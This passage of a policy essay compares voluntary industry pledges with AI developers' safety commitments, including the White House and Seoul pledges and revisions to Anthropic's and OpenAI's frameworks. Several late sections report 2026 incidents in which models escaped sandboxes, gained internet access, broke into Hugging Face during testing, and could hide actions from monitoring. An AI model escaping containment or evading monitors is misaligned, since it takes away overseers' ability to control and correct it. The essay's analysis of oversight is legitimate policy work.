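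In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a binding standard, and the agency issued one in April 2024. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. The industry's main trade association sued in January 2025 to overturn it, arguing that the requirements were not practicable with available technology. As issued, the rule gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply, so there are no results yet to compare with those of the voluntary promise.

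The promise therefore put basic automatic brakes in most new cars years before the regulation could require better ones. That was a benefit, but NHTSA could have accepted the promise in 2016 and started work on the stricter standard at the same time.

### The PFOA stewardship programme

PFOA is a chemical that manufacturers used to make non-stick coatings. It barely breaks down in the environment and builds up in people's blood. In January 2006 the EPA asked eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to cut PFOA and related chemicals in their emissions and products by 95% from 2000 levels by 2010. It also asked them to work towards eliminating these chemicals by 2015, and all eight agreed.

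The EPA had no draft ban to threaten the companies with. A federal appeals court had overturned most of its asbestos ban in 1991, so a PFOA ban under the same law would have been hard to defend. But the companies had other reasons to worry. People living near a DuPont plant in West Virginia had sued over contaminated drinking water, and in December 2005 DuPont had agreed to a $16.5 million settlement of the EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks.

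The companies reported their progress every year, and the EPA concluded that all eight had met the programme's goals. Most stopped making or importing the chemicals and switched to substitutes, while others left the business. The progress data came from the companies themselves, but independent evidence points the same way. US government surveys found that average PFOA levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 70% between 1999 and 2018.

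That decline doesn't show how much difference the programme made. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, six years before the EPA's invitation. Because the programme measured cuts from 2000, companies also got credit for cuts they had made before joining. Eight of the main manufacturers took part, so researchers had few similar companies to compare them with.

The target also covered only certain chemicals. DuPont replaced PFOA with GenX, and in 2017 people in North Carolina learned that GenX was in their drinking water. Manufacturers outside the programme, especially in China, kept producing PFOA. In 2020 the EPA issued a rule requiring companies to notify it before resuming uses that the industry had phased out. The agency could then review and restrict their plans, so the rule helped preserve what the voluntary programme had achieved.

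### Comparing the four programmes

| | Responsible Care | European cars | US brakes | PFOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable target | None for pollution | 140 g/km by 2008 | 95% of vehicles by 2022–23 | 95% cut by 2010, elimination by 2015 |
| Companies | 130 to 160 in the 1990s | 11, with one joint target | 20, each with its own target | 8, each with its own target |
| Threat | General fear of regulation | Binding law, announced in 2007 | Petition refused in 2017, law ordered in 2021 | Lawsuits and EPA enforcement, but no draft ban |
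| Outside checking | None required until 2005, then of management systems | Government data that named no company | Companies' own figures, published by name | Companies' own reports to the EPA |
| Result | No sign of less pollution, possibly fewer accidents | 152 g/km in 2008 | Target met, but the brakes could be weak | Target met, but with new substitutes |

The two programmes that met their targets gave each company its own measurable goal, while the European car makers shared one. The European car makers also had to work against their customers' tastes. The average engine power of new cars in the EU rose from 77 to 84 kilowatts between 2002 and 2007, which made emissions harder to cut. In contrast, car makers could advertise automatic brakes. Customer demand may explain as much of the difference in results as the design of the promises does.

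The success of voluntary programmes didn't depend simply on outside checking. The US brake and PFOA programmes relied on companies' own figures and succeeded, while Responsible Care's independent auditors made no measurable difference. Anyone could buy a car and check whether it had automatic brakes, so a company would have risked a lot by lying. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a chemical plant is well run.

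King and Lenox point to another self-regulation scheme that seemed to work even though outsiders could see little. US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. By 2000 it had twice given its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have succeeded because a regulator could punish companies that cheated. The nuclear industry was also smaller and faced less competition than the chemical industry.

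### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

Of these conditions, AI developers best meet the one on the number of companies. Only a handful build the most advanced models, so each knows its own conduct matters, and a reviewer can follow all of them. But the PFOA case shows that when only the main companies sign up, companies outside the agreement or in another country can carry on as before.

AI developers can set measurable targets for testing, but not yet for how much danger remains. The carmakers' promise on automatic emergency braking had a similar gap, because it counted the cars that had the technology and required little of its performance. But research had already shown that automatic braking prevented crashes. Nobody has comparable evidence that any set of AI tests prevents catastrophes, so a promise to test 95% of models is worth less than a promise to put automatic braking in 95%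 of cars.

The threat of binding rules varies by place. In the EU, the rules already exist. In the US, the federal threat depends mainly on Congress, though state laws and lawsuits add some pressure. The PFOA case suggests that liability can help motivate companies even when a ban is unlikely. But people could measure PFOA in their own water and blood, whereas victims of an AI-assisted attack might never learn which model the attackers used.

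Outsiders have begun to check AI developers, but the evaluators inside OpenAI are not checking whether the company keeps its promises. Market pressure also works against careful developers, as it did against the European car makers.

Delay matters more for AI than it did in any of the four cases. The Commission took about eight years to decide that the car makers' promise was failing and almost three more to get a binding law. Cars kept emitting carbon dioxide in the meantime, but the EU could still tighten its limits later. Eight years would cover many generations of AI models, and a later rule could not undo a catastrophe. An AI commitment would need checks every few months, with interim targets hard enough to expose a developer that is putting off the difficult part.

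Four programmes can't prove that these conditions make promises work. They differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single condition, and only Responsible Care had enough non-members for researchers to compare with members. Companies may also agree to precise individual targets when they already know they can meet them cheaply, as 3M did when it joined a programme to phase out a chemical it had already decided to stop making. The promise would then succeed because it was easy, not because the target was precise. A reviewer can check for this by finding out what each developer was already doing, or had decided to do, when it signed.

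## Have AI developers kept their commitments?

The oldest safety promises that AI developers made to a government date from July 2023, so researchers have had time to check on them, as economists did with the chemical industry. A reviewer has to find out separately whether companies kept a promise, whether it was a good one, and whether it reduced the risk. A company can easily keep a promise that was never worth much, and it can keep a sensible one without making anyone safer, for example because the danger came from something the promise didn't cover. Hardly any of the published evidence is about whether promises reduced risk.

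### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. red-team new models, with both their own staff and outside experts acting as attackers;
2. work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments;
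3. protect the weights (trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
7. prioritise research on risks to society;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described the AI companies' voluntary commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". European car makers, by contrast, had offered their 1998 promise as a complete substitute for a law. The White House document doesn't specify whose regulations would count, or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. Congress has passed no comparable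 law, but the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 now cover some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed.

The commitments also had design weaknesses. None of the eight explicitly obliged a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. In the July version, the commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and any other model already released. In the September version, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version committed a company to test a smaller model that was unusually good at biology before releasing it.

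### Thirty questions for 16 companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their original wording. A company got a point for an indicator only if documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required, so press reports and leaks didn't count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled any disagreements.

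The seventh commitment shows how much they had to interpret. In it, companies "commit generally" to five things, and the researchers turned four of them into indicators:

| Words of the commitment | Example of evidence that earned the point | Companies with the point |
|---|---|---|
| "empowering trust and safety teams" | Google includes trust and safety assessments in its preparations for launching a model | 2 of 16 |
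| "advancing AI safety research" | Scale AI published a test of models' knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction | 12 of 16 |
| "advancing privacy" | Salesforce built a tool that reduces the personal information in users' prompts | 10 of 16 |
| "protecting children" | Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to a US clearing house | 11 of 16 |
| "working to proactively manage the risks of AI" | No indicator | |

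To earn the point for trust and safety, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee but did not earn the point because it did not mention a trust and safety team. The standard for protecting children was looser. Meta earned that point by working with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, because the White House had never defined what would be enough to meet a commitment.

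The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 combinations, nearly a quarter, and the study cites ambiguous wording as a core reason. A promise needed clearer wording if two people who have studied the same text and evidence can't agree on whether the company kept it.

### The scores

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. All 16 companies had described what their models could do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House's list, and only they had a standing arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

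Companies did worst at protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 companies at zero. Those headline figures count Palantir as a zero. The study's detailed table gives Palantir full marks by default because it isn't known to develop frontier models, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Similar defaults raised the average for labelling AI-generated content to 92%, the highest for any of the eight commitments. Anthropic got all four points for labelling because it makes no models that generate audio or images. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

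The overall average also depends on how the indicators are weighted. The commitment to public reporting has seven indicators and the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws has two, so public reporting affects a company's total three and a half times as much. If each commitment counts equally, the average falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google for third place.

### What the scores can't show

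A zero means only that the researchers found too little public evidence, and most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any. Salesforce, for instance, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because nothing showed that they covered the required dangers. Companies also have good reason not to reveal much about how they protect their models. Still, for each security indicator, at least one company had published enough to meet it, so others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its promise, but it does show that outsiders couldn't confirm the company had kept it.

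The scores also don't measure how much more companies did because they signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the commitments better. If so, the companies with the best scores may have had the least to change. A researcher could test this by scoring the same companies' practices in 2022 and those of developers that never signed, such as xAI and Mistral AI. The study does neither, so it can't separate the effect of signing from existing differences between companies that sign and those that don't. It recommends that future signatories report on their actions after about six months, partly to clarify what they would have done anyway.

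None of the 30 indicators measures harm. OpenAI earned one point because its published report on a model called o1 described red-teaming in every required area. It would have earned the same point however many dangerous flaws the testers had found, and whether or not OpenAI had fixed them. A programme that teaches students to use AI counts for as much as a full set of tests for dangers such as biological weapons.

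### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a more demanding set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, and four more joined later. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a signatory promises to:

- set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it chose them and give specific examples;
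- assess risks before it deploys a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
- go on developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the thresholds;
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards can't keep the risk below them;
- publish a safety framework covering severe risks before the next summit, which took place in France in early 2025.

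These promises tie a bad assessment result to a decision about the model, which the 2023 commitments did not do. But the company still chooses the thresholds, with advice from its government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough.

A reviewer who only counts broken promises may prefer the developer with the less safe model. Suppose developer A promises safeguards for any model that could guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon, while developer B promises them for any model that could help with one difficult step. Each then builds a model that can help with three steps. Developer A can release its model with no safeguards and still keep its promise. Developer B has to add safeguards first, and if they are slightly too weak, it has broken its promise even though its model is safer than A's.

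### Who has published a framework?

The promise to publish is the easiest to check. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

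IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR lists them separately from the other six. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count both as failing to honour the commitment, bringing the total to eight. That seems the better reading for IBM, because the companies committed in Seoul to set out how they would manage severe risks, and IBM's summary doesn't do this.

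The promise to publish a safety framework contains no exception for companies without a model among the most advanced. Some of the eight might still argue that they build nothing dangerous enough to need a framework. The commitments concern only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories may have no such model. Mistral AI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which commits companies to write a safety framework before they put their most advanced models on the market. But a framework that only a regulator can read would not meet Mistral AI's promise in Seoul to publish one.

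None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. But 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024 and pledged to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyber attacks, but it didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how well it kept this pledge. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

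### Have the thresholds changed anything?

It is much harder to find out whether companies kept the promise to stop at a threshold. In a few cases, thresholds have changed a company's behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed one of its thresholds. Zhang and colleagues report that it launched the model with stronger protection for the weights and better defences against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), an alert threshold for cyber attacks led Google DeepMind to test more often and bring forward its safeguards.

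In both cases the company added precautions, as the Seoul text requires. The promise not to deploy applies only when no safeguard is good enough, so neither case tests it. In court, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee described model delays that may come closer to testing it, but nobody has publicly linked those delays to a threshold. If a developer never reports that a model was too dangerous to release, it may have built no such model, set its thresholds too high or overlooked a result. An outsider needs the test records to know which.

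### How good are the frameworks?

Several groups have graded the contents of the frameworks, which is closer to judging whether a promise is well designed than whether it was kept. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, regularly publishes an index of AI companies. For its 2025 grades, it examined, among other things, each framework's approach to evaluating and handling risks.

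The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) suggests that companies' safety frameworks can omit parts of what the companies promised in Seoul. It found that Anthropic had thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, but had not included how it defined them. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a list of the weapons-related capabilities that worried it and shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the government's AI Safety Institute. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold details that would increase risk, so keeping the list private is defensible, but it is harder to see why an explanation of the thresholds would have to be secret.

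The same grading found that Meta's framework doesn't require any specific safeguards for a dangerous model. It gives examples, including filters against misuse and a staged release, but the choice depends on the model and how Meta plans to release it. Like a promise of "robust safeguards", this wording is too vague for a reviewer to show that Meta had chosen too few.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade. Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral AI received failing grades, with Mistral AI last.

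xAI had kept its promise to publish a framework and failed anyway, which shows how little publication guarantees. The overall grade is only a rough guide to the promises, though. It also covers matters such as technical research and governance, so a company could improve its grade by publishing more research without promising anything new.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling (2025) grades the frameworks themselves more strictly and calculates that a company would score 51% if it adopted all its peers' leading practices. That is almost three times the median score, which is therefore about 18%. The other 49 points are for things that no company does fully.

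Stelling argues that higher scores look feasible, because at least one company already follows each of the practices that make up the industry's combined score of 51%. For the large developers, this is a persuasive answer to the objection that the scale is too demanding for a young field. But a small company might struggle to afford everything that Google, Microsoft and Anthropic do between them.

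The six large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% for keeping the White House commitments, while the typical framework earned about 18% for its content. These scores can both be right, because it is fairly easy to show some evidence of having kept a loose promise and much harder to write a strict one. OpenAI ranked ahead of Anthropic on the White House commitments and behind it in the 2026 index, but the two rankings cover different years and subjects.

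Grades for a framework's text also go out of date. Anthropic has issued five new versions of its framework since February 2026, according to METR's list. The grades reward detail, but a company that follows a short framework may be safer than one that ignores a long one. A grade for a framework's content cannot show that the company's models became less dangerous.

### Did any promise cover the incidents of 2026?

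During tests in 2026, models at several laboratories took unauthorised actions, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Reviewers can use these incidents to test what the developers' commitments cover, by checking whether any commitment applied.

The White House commitments do little to prevent a model from breaking into other people's computers during testing. Companies promised to red-team major public releases, with attention to cyber capabilities and to a model's ability to copy itself. A company can therefore keep this promise by testing whether its model can break into computers. The text doesn't require the company to contain the model during that test, so a break-in could happen while the company was keeping its promise. The security commitment doesn't address this risk, because it only covers protecting the model from thieves and disloyal staff.

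The Seoul commitments come closer to covering a model that attacks a stranger's systems during a test. Signatories promised to develop their models responsibly and to assess risks throughout a model's life, which should include testing. A critic could argue that a company that lets such an attack happen has broken that promise. The company could answer that it assessed the risks and got one assessment wrong. Nothing in the text would settle the argument, since it doesn't require companies to isolate a model during tests, monitor it, stop the test if something goes wrong or tell the people affected.

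OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cyber capabilities. A developer usually learns that a model has crossed a threshold by testing it, so safeguards that begin only after a bad result can't make the test itself safe. To make the test safe, the developer would have to assume beforehand that the model might already be dangerous.

The incidents suggest that the 2023 and 2024 commitments left out something important, but they don't prove that any company broke them. They also show that the risk remained, although nobody can say whether there would have been more incidents without the commitments. Some of the promised testing may have exposed dangerous behaviour before it reached customers.

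A developer could close much of this gap with a more specific promise. It could promise that an outside engineer will confirm the model is isolated before any test in which it can run code or reach a network. It could also promise that staff will stop the test at the first sign of activity outside the test, and that it will inform anyone affected within 48 hours. The rule on stopping is meant for warnings like the one OpenAI's staff reportedly set aside in June.

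Reviewers should be careful about comparing developers by the incidents they report. A developer that finds three incidents in 10,000 closely monitored tests will look worse than one that reports none because it didn't monitor its tests. A fairer comparison would require every developer to disclose how many tests it ran, how it monitored them, and what it found.

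## What happens to adequacy when a developer can change its own commitment?

A developer can usually rewrite a commitment after a reviewer has judged it. Anyone who approved Anthropic's safety framework in February 2026, for example, approved a version that the company has since revised four times.

### How a promise can weaken without a breach

Suppose a government accepts a promise instead of writing a rule. Over the next year or two, legislators turn to other matters and the campaign for the rule loses supporters, so the rule becomes less likely to pass. Then keeping the promise starts to hurt the developer's business, perhaps because a rival is about to release a better model. The developer doesn't need anyone else's agreement to change the promise, so it amends the text and complies with the new version, and a reviewer who counts breaches will find none.

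In the earlier worked example, a 30% chance of a rule led the developer to promise up to 5.5 units of safety effort, and the public gave up a threat worth 3 units. If the chance later falls to 5%, the rule's expected cost to the developer falls to 5, and the developer has reason to keep up no more than about 2.2 units of effort, which is less than the public gave up.

Banning all changes would cause other problems. Tests go out of date, and a developer that can't correct a mistake must either follow a bad procedure or break its word. A reviewer therefore has to work out why a developer changed its promise. If it drops a biology test because harmless models now fail it too, it is responding to evidence. If it drops the test because a rival's model comes out next week, it is responding to competition. Developers have little reason to admit the second motive, but a reviewer can ask:

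- Would the change make sense if the developer had no rivals?
- Can outsiders check the evidence for it?
- Did it come shortly before a release, or just as a requirement was about to apply?
- Did the developer replace what it removed with something about as strong?
- Has the developer ever made the promise stricter?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good test of these questions because the company publishes the policy's old versions and explains most changes. The table draws on the changelog in the July 2026 version.

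| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of every three, unless computing power grows quickly | Frequent deadlines left too little time to improve the tests |
| May 2025 | A security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the dangers in question |
| February 2026 | The pledge to pause becomes conditional on competitors | Rivals, politics and unclear test results |
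| April 2026 | The company's trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given |
| July 2026 | AI that speeds up research doesn't cross a threshold if overall progress stays steady | The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration |

Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in October 2024, just after finishing a round of tests three days late. The timing is less suspicious than it looks because Anthropic (2026) disclosed the lapse on its own website and its reason for the longer interval would apply even to a company with no rivals.

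The timing of the May 2025 change is more troubling, because it took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied the security standard to a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it revised the standard in October 2024.

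The July 2026 change is hard to classify. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to define, which is believable. But its strictest duties depend on that definition, and its models may be getting close to the threshold. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but of AI progress in general and from a different baseline. When a measurement is this close to a threshold, a small change in wording can decide whether the duties apply.

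### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The May 2025 version still called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Neither pledge depended on what other companies did.

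Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, commits the company to delay in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
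- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

In version 3.0, "highly capable" described only a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. A model could therefore be dangerously good at designing biological weapons without triggering either commitment. For that danger, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, but it doesn't promise to wait until they are good enough.

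The two commitments also don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and couldn't show that all its competitors were safe. Yet this is when a developer is under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a lead large enough to trigger the first commitment. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic may also pause in other situations and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

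### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic has replaced the general pledge with a public roadmap of safety goals and a report, published every three to six months, on the risks of its models. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Another outside party checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures.

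The roadmap's goals are not binding, but outsiders can track them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording and target dates of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme did. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and announced in October 2026 that it had met the goal. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can see that it didn't lower the target first.

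Another new requirement applies when the risks that other companies' models already pose are a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must then approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and precautions with its competitors'. This gives reviewers a written record of the argument, which the older policy did not require.

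### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and more powerful models were available by the time longer laboratory studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and come to favour competitiveness over safety. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

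Only the first reason is mainly about evidence, and it supports only part of the change. If fixed thresholds are ambiguous, it makes sense to replace them with a duty to argue that a model is safe, as version 3.0 does. But ambiguity doesn't explain why Anthropic should go ahead when that argument fails. The impossibility of perfect security doesn't explain this either, because a company with no rivals could wait.

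Competition explains the weaker duty to delay. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

This argument could be right, but it depends heavily on figures that nobody knows. Suppose each of four careless companies adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a careful company adds 1 point but does research that makes the others safer. If the research cuts each rival's contribution to 2.5 points, the total is 11 points with the careful company and 12 without it. If the research cuts it only to 2.9 points, the total with the careful company is 12.6, and the world would be safer if that company stopped. The careful company will probably make the estimate itself, and it has a commercial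 interest in the answer.

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage laws binding everybody, and it cited the lack of federal progress as a reason to promise less. This is also awkward for anyone who would accept a promise in place of a rule, because the promise weakened when the prospect of a rule faded. The result is similar in the economic models, although companies in those models make promises to avoid a law and Anthropic says it wants one.

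### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI had made a narrower exception in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stated that the company might "adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective" (presumably than the rival's). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

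OpenAI's clause is easier to check than Anthropic's commitments because it depends on a rival's release, which outsiders can usually observe. OpenAI's starting point is also stricter, because its requirements apply until a rival acts recklessly, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only after Anthropic has established that it is ahead or that its rivals are safe.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, because each developer can compare its own contribution with a danger that already exists. Suppose one reckless release adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and five other companies then relax their safeguards, each adding 0.2 points. Each might decide that its own increase isn't meaningful, but together they double the added risk. A better condition would count the combined effect of every developer that relied on such a clause.

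### Why did developers hold back in 2026?

A defender of flexible promises can point out that developers showed more visible restraint in 2026 than before, even as Anthropic loosened the wording of its own commitment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments that month.

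In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI's September training pause lasted 11 days. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned this only on 23 October, when OpenAI described its new offline training environment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

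OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

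OpenAI paused training twice, each time after a model had already escaped. Press accounts don't mention a threshold in OpenAI's framework, so the incidents explain the pauses better than the company's written commitments do. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging, because staff objected and the company held back a finished product. But none of this shows that OpenAI would stop before the first incident, as a promise to pause is supposed to guarantee.

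Anthropic's latest decision is closer to that. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if progress is too slow. It is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has paused the general release of new advanced models as well, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

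The revised policy probably didn't require this delay. Amodei's description of the race suggests that Anthropic lacked the clear lead that would trigger the first commitment, and he didn't claim that all its rivals were safe. So Anthropic held back voluntarily, much as the old pledge might have required. That is evidence for the defenders' view that its conduct doesn't depend on the pledge. But because no commitment required the delay, Anthropic can end it at any time.

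Outside pressure may have contributed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the weeks before the announcement, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each of these mattered, or whether the incidents at other laboratories mattered more.

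One of Anthropic's new measures gives a rough idea of how much competition weakens a voluntary commitment. Amodei, its chief executive, wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, less than a quarter of even the shorter period he proposes. A trial might reasonably start small, but the difference also suggests how much a company is willing to risk while its rivals promise nothing similar.

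### Is it costly to abandon a promise?

People disagree about whether Anthropic's earlier pledge was ever firm. An Anthropic insider writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding and that he should hold the company to account.

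If outsiders believed such assurances, Anthropic gained trust from a promise that was weaker than it seemed, and it could now lose some of that trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reads the new version as giving up hard commitments and relying on arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. But he credits the company for honesty, because officially dropping a promise is better than silently breaking it later. A reviewer who penalized every open revision would give developers a reason to keep the old wording and quietly do less. thezvi thinks something like this has already happened to the September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, which he says has "not entirely survived contact with reality".

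A developer that drops a commitment might suffer more from its employees' reaction than from the public's. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became interested in the practice once candidates told them this. If he is right, dropping a practice should make recruiting harder. The researchers' departures are consistent with this, but they complained partly about Anthropic speeding up AI research, so their leaving is weak evidence about the pledge.

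Investors seem not to have minded much when Anthropic dropped the pledge. Nine months later, the company raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. Its shares then rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors may have been rewarding caution, in which case keeping a promise could do developers less financial harm than they fear. But the rise is weak evidence of this, because there were also rumours that weekend of a breakthrough at Anthropic in defeating encryption.

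An openly announced change would probably have few legal consequences. A deception claim would have to rest on what Anthropic led people to believe before February, and Anthropic's right to revise the policy would be an obvious defence. Weakening the Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily breach California's SB 53 either, because Anthropic addresses that law's requirements mainly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

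A company that abandons a promise seems to lose some goodwill but not much money, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on concern for reputation to make it keep an expensive commitment.

### Remedies for unilateral change

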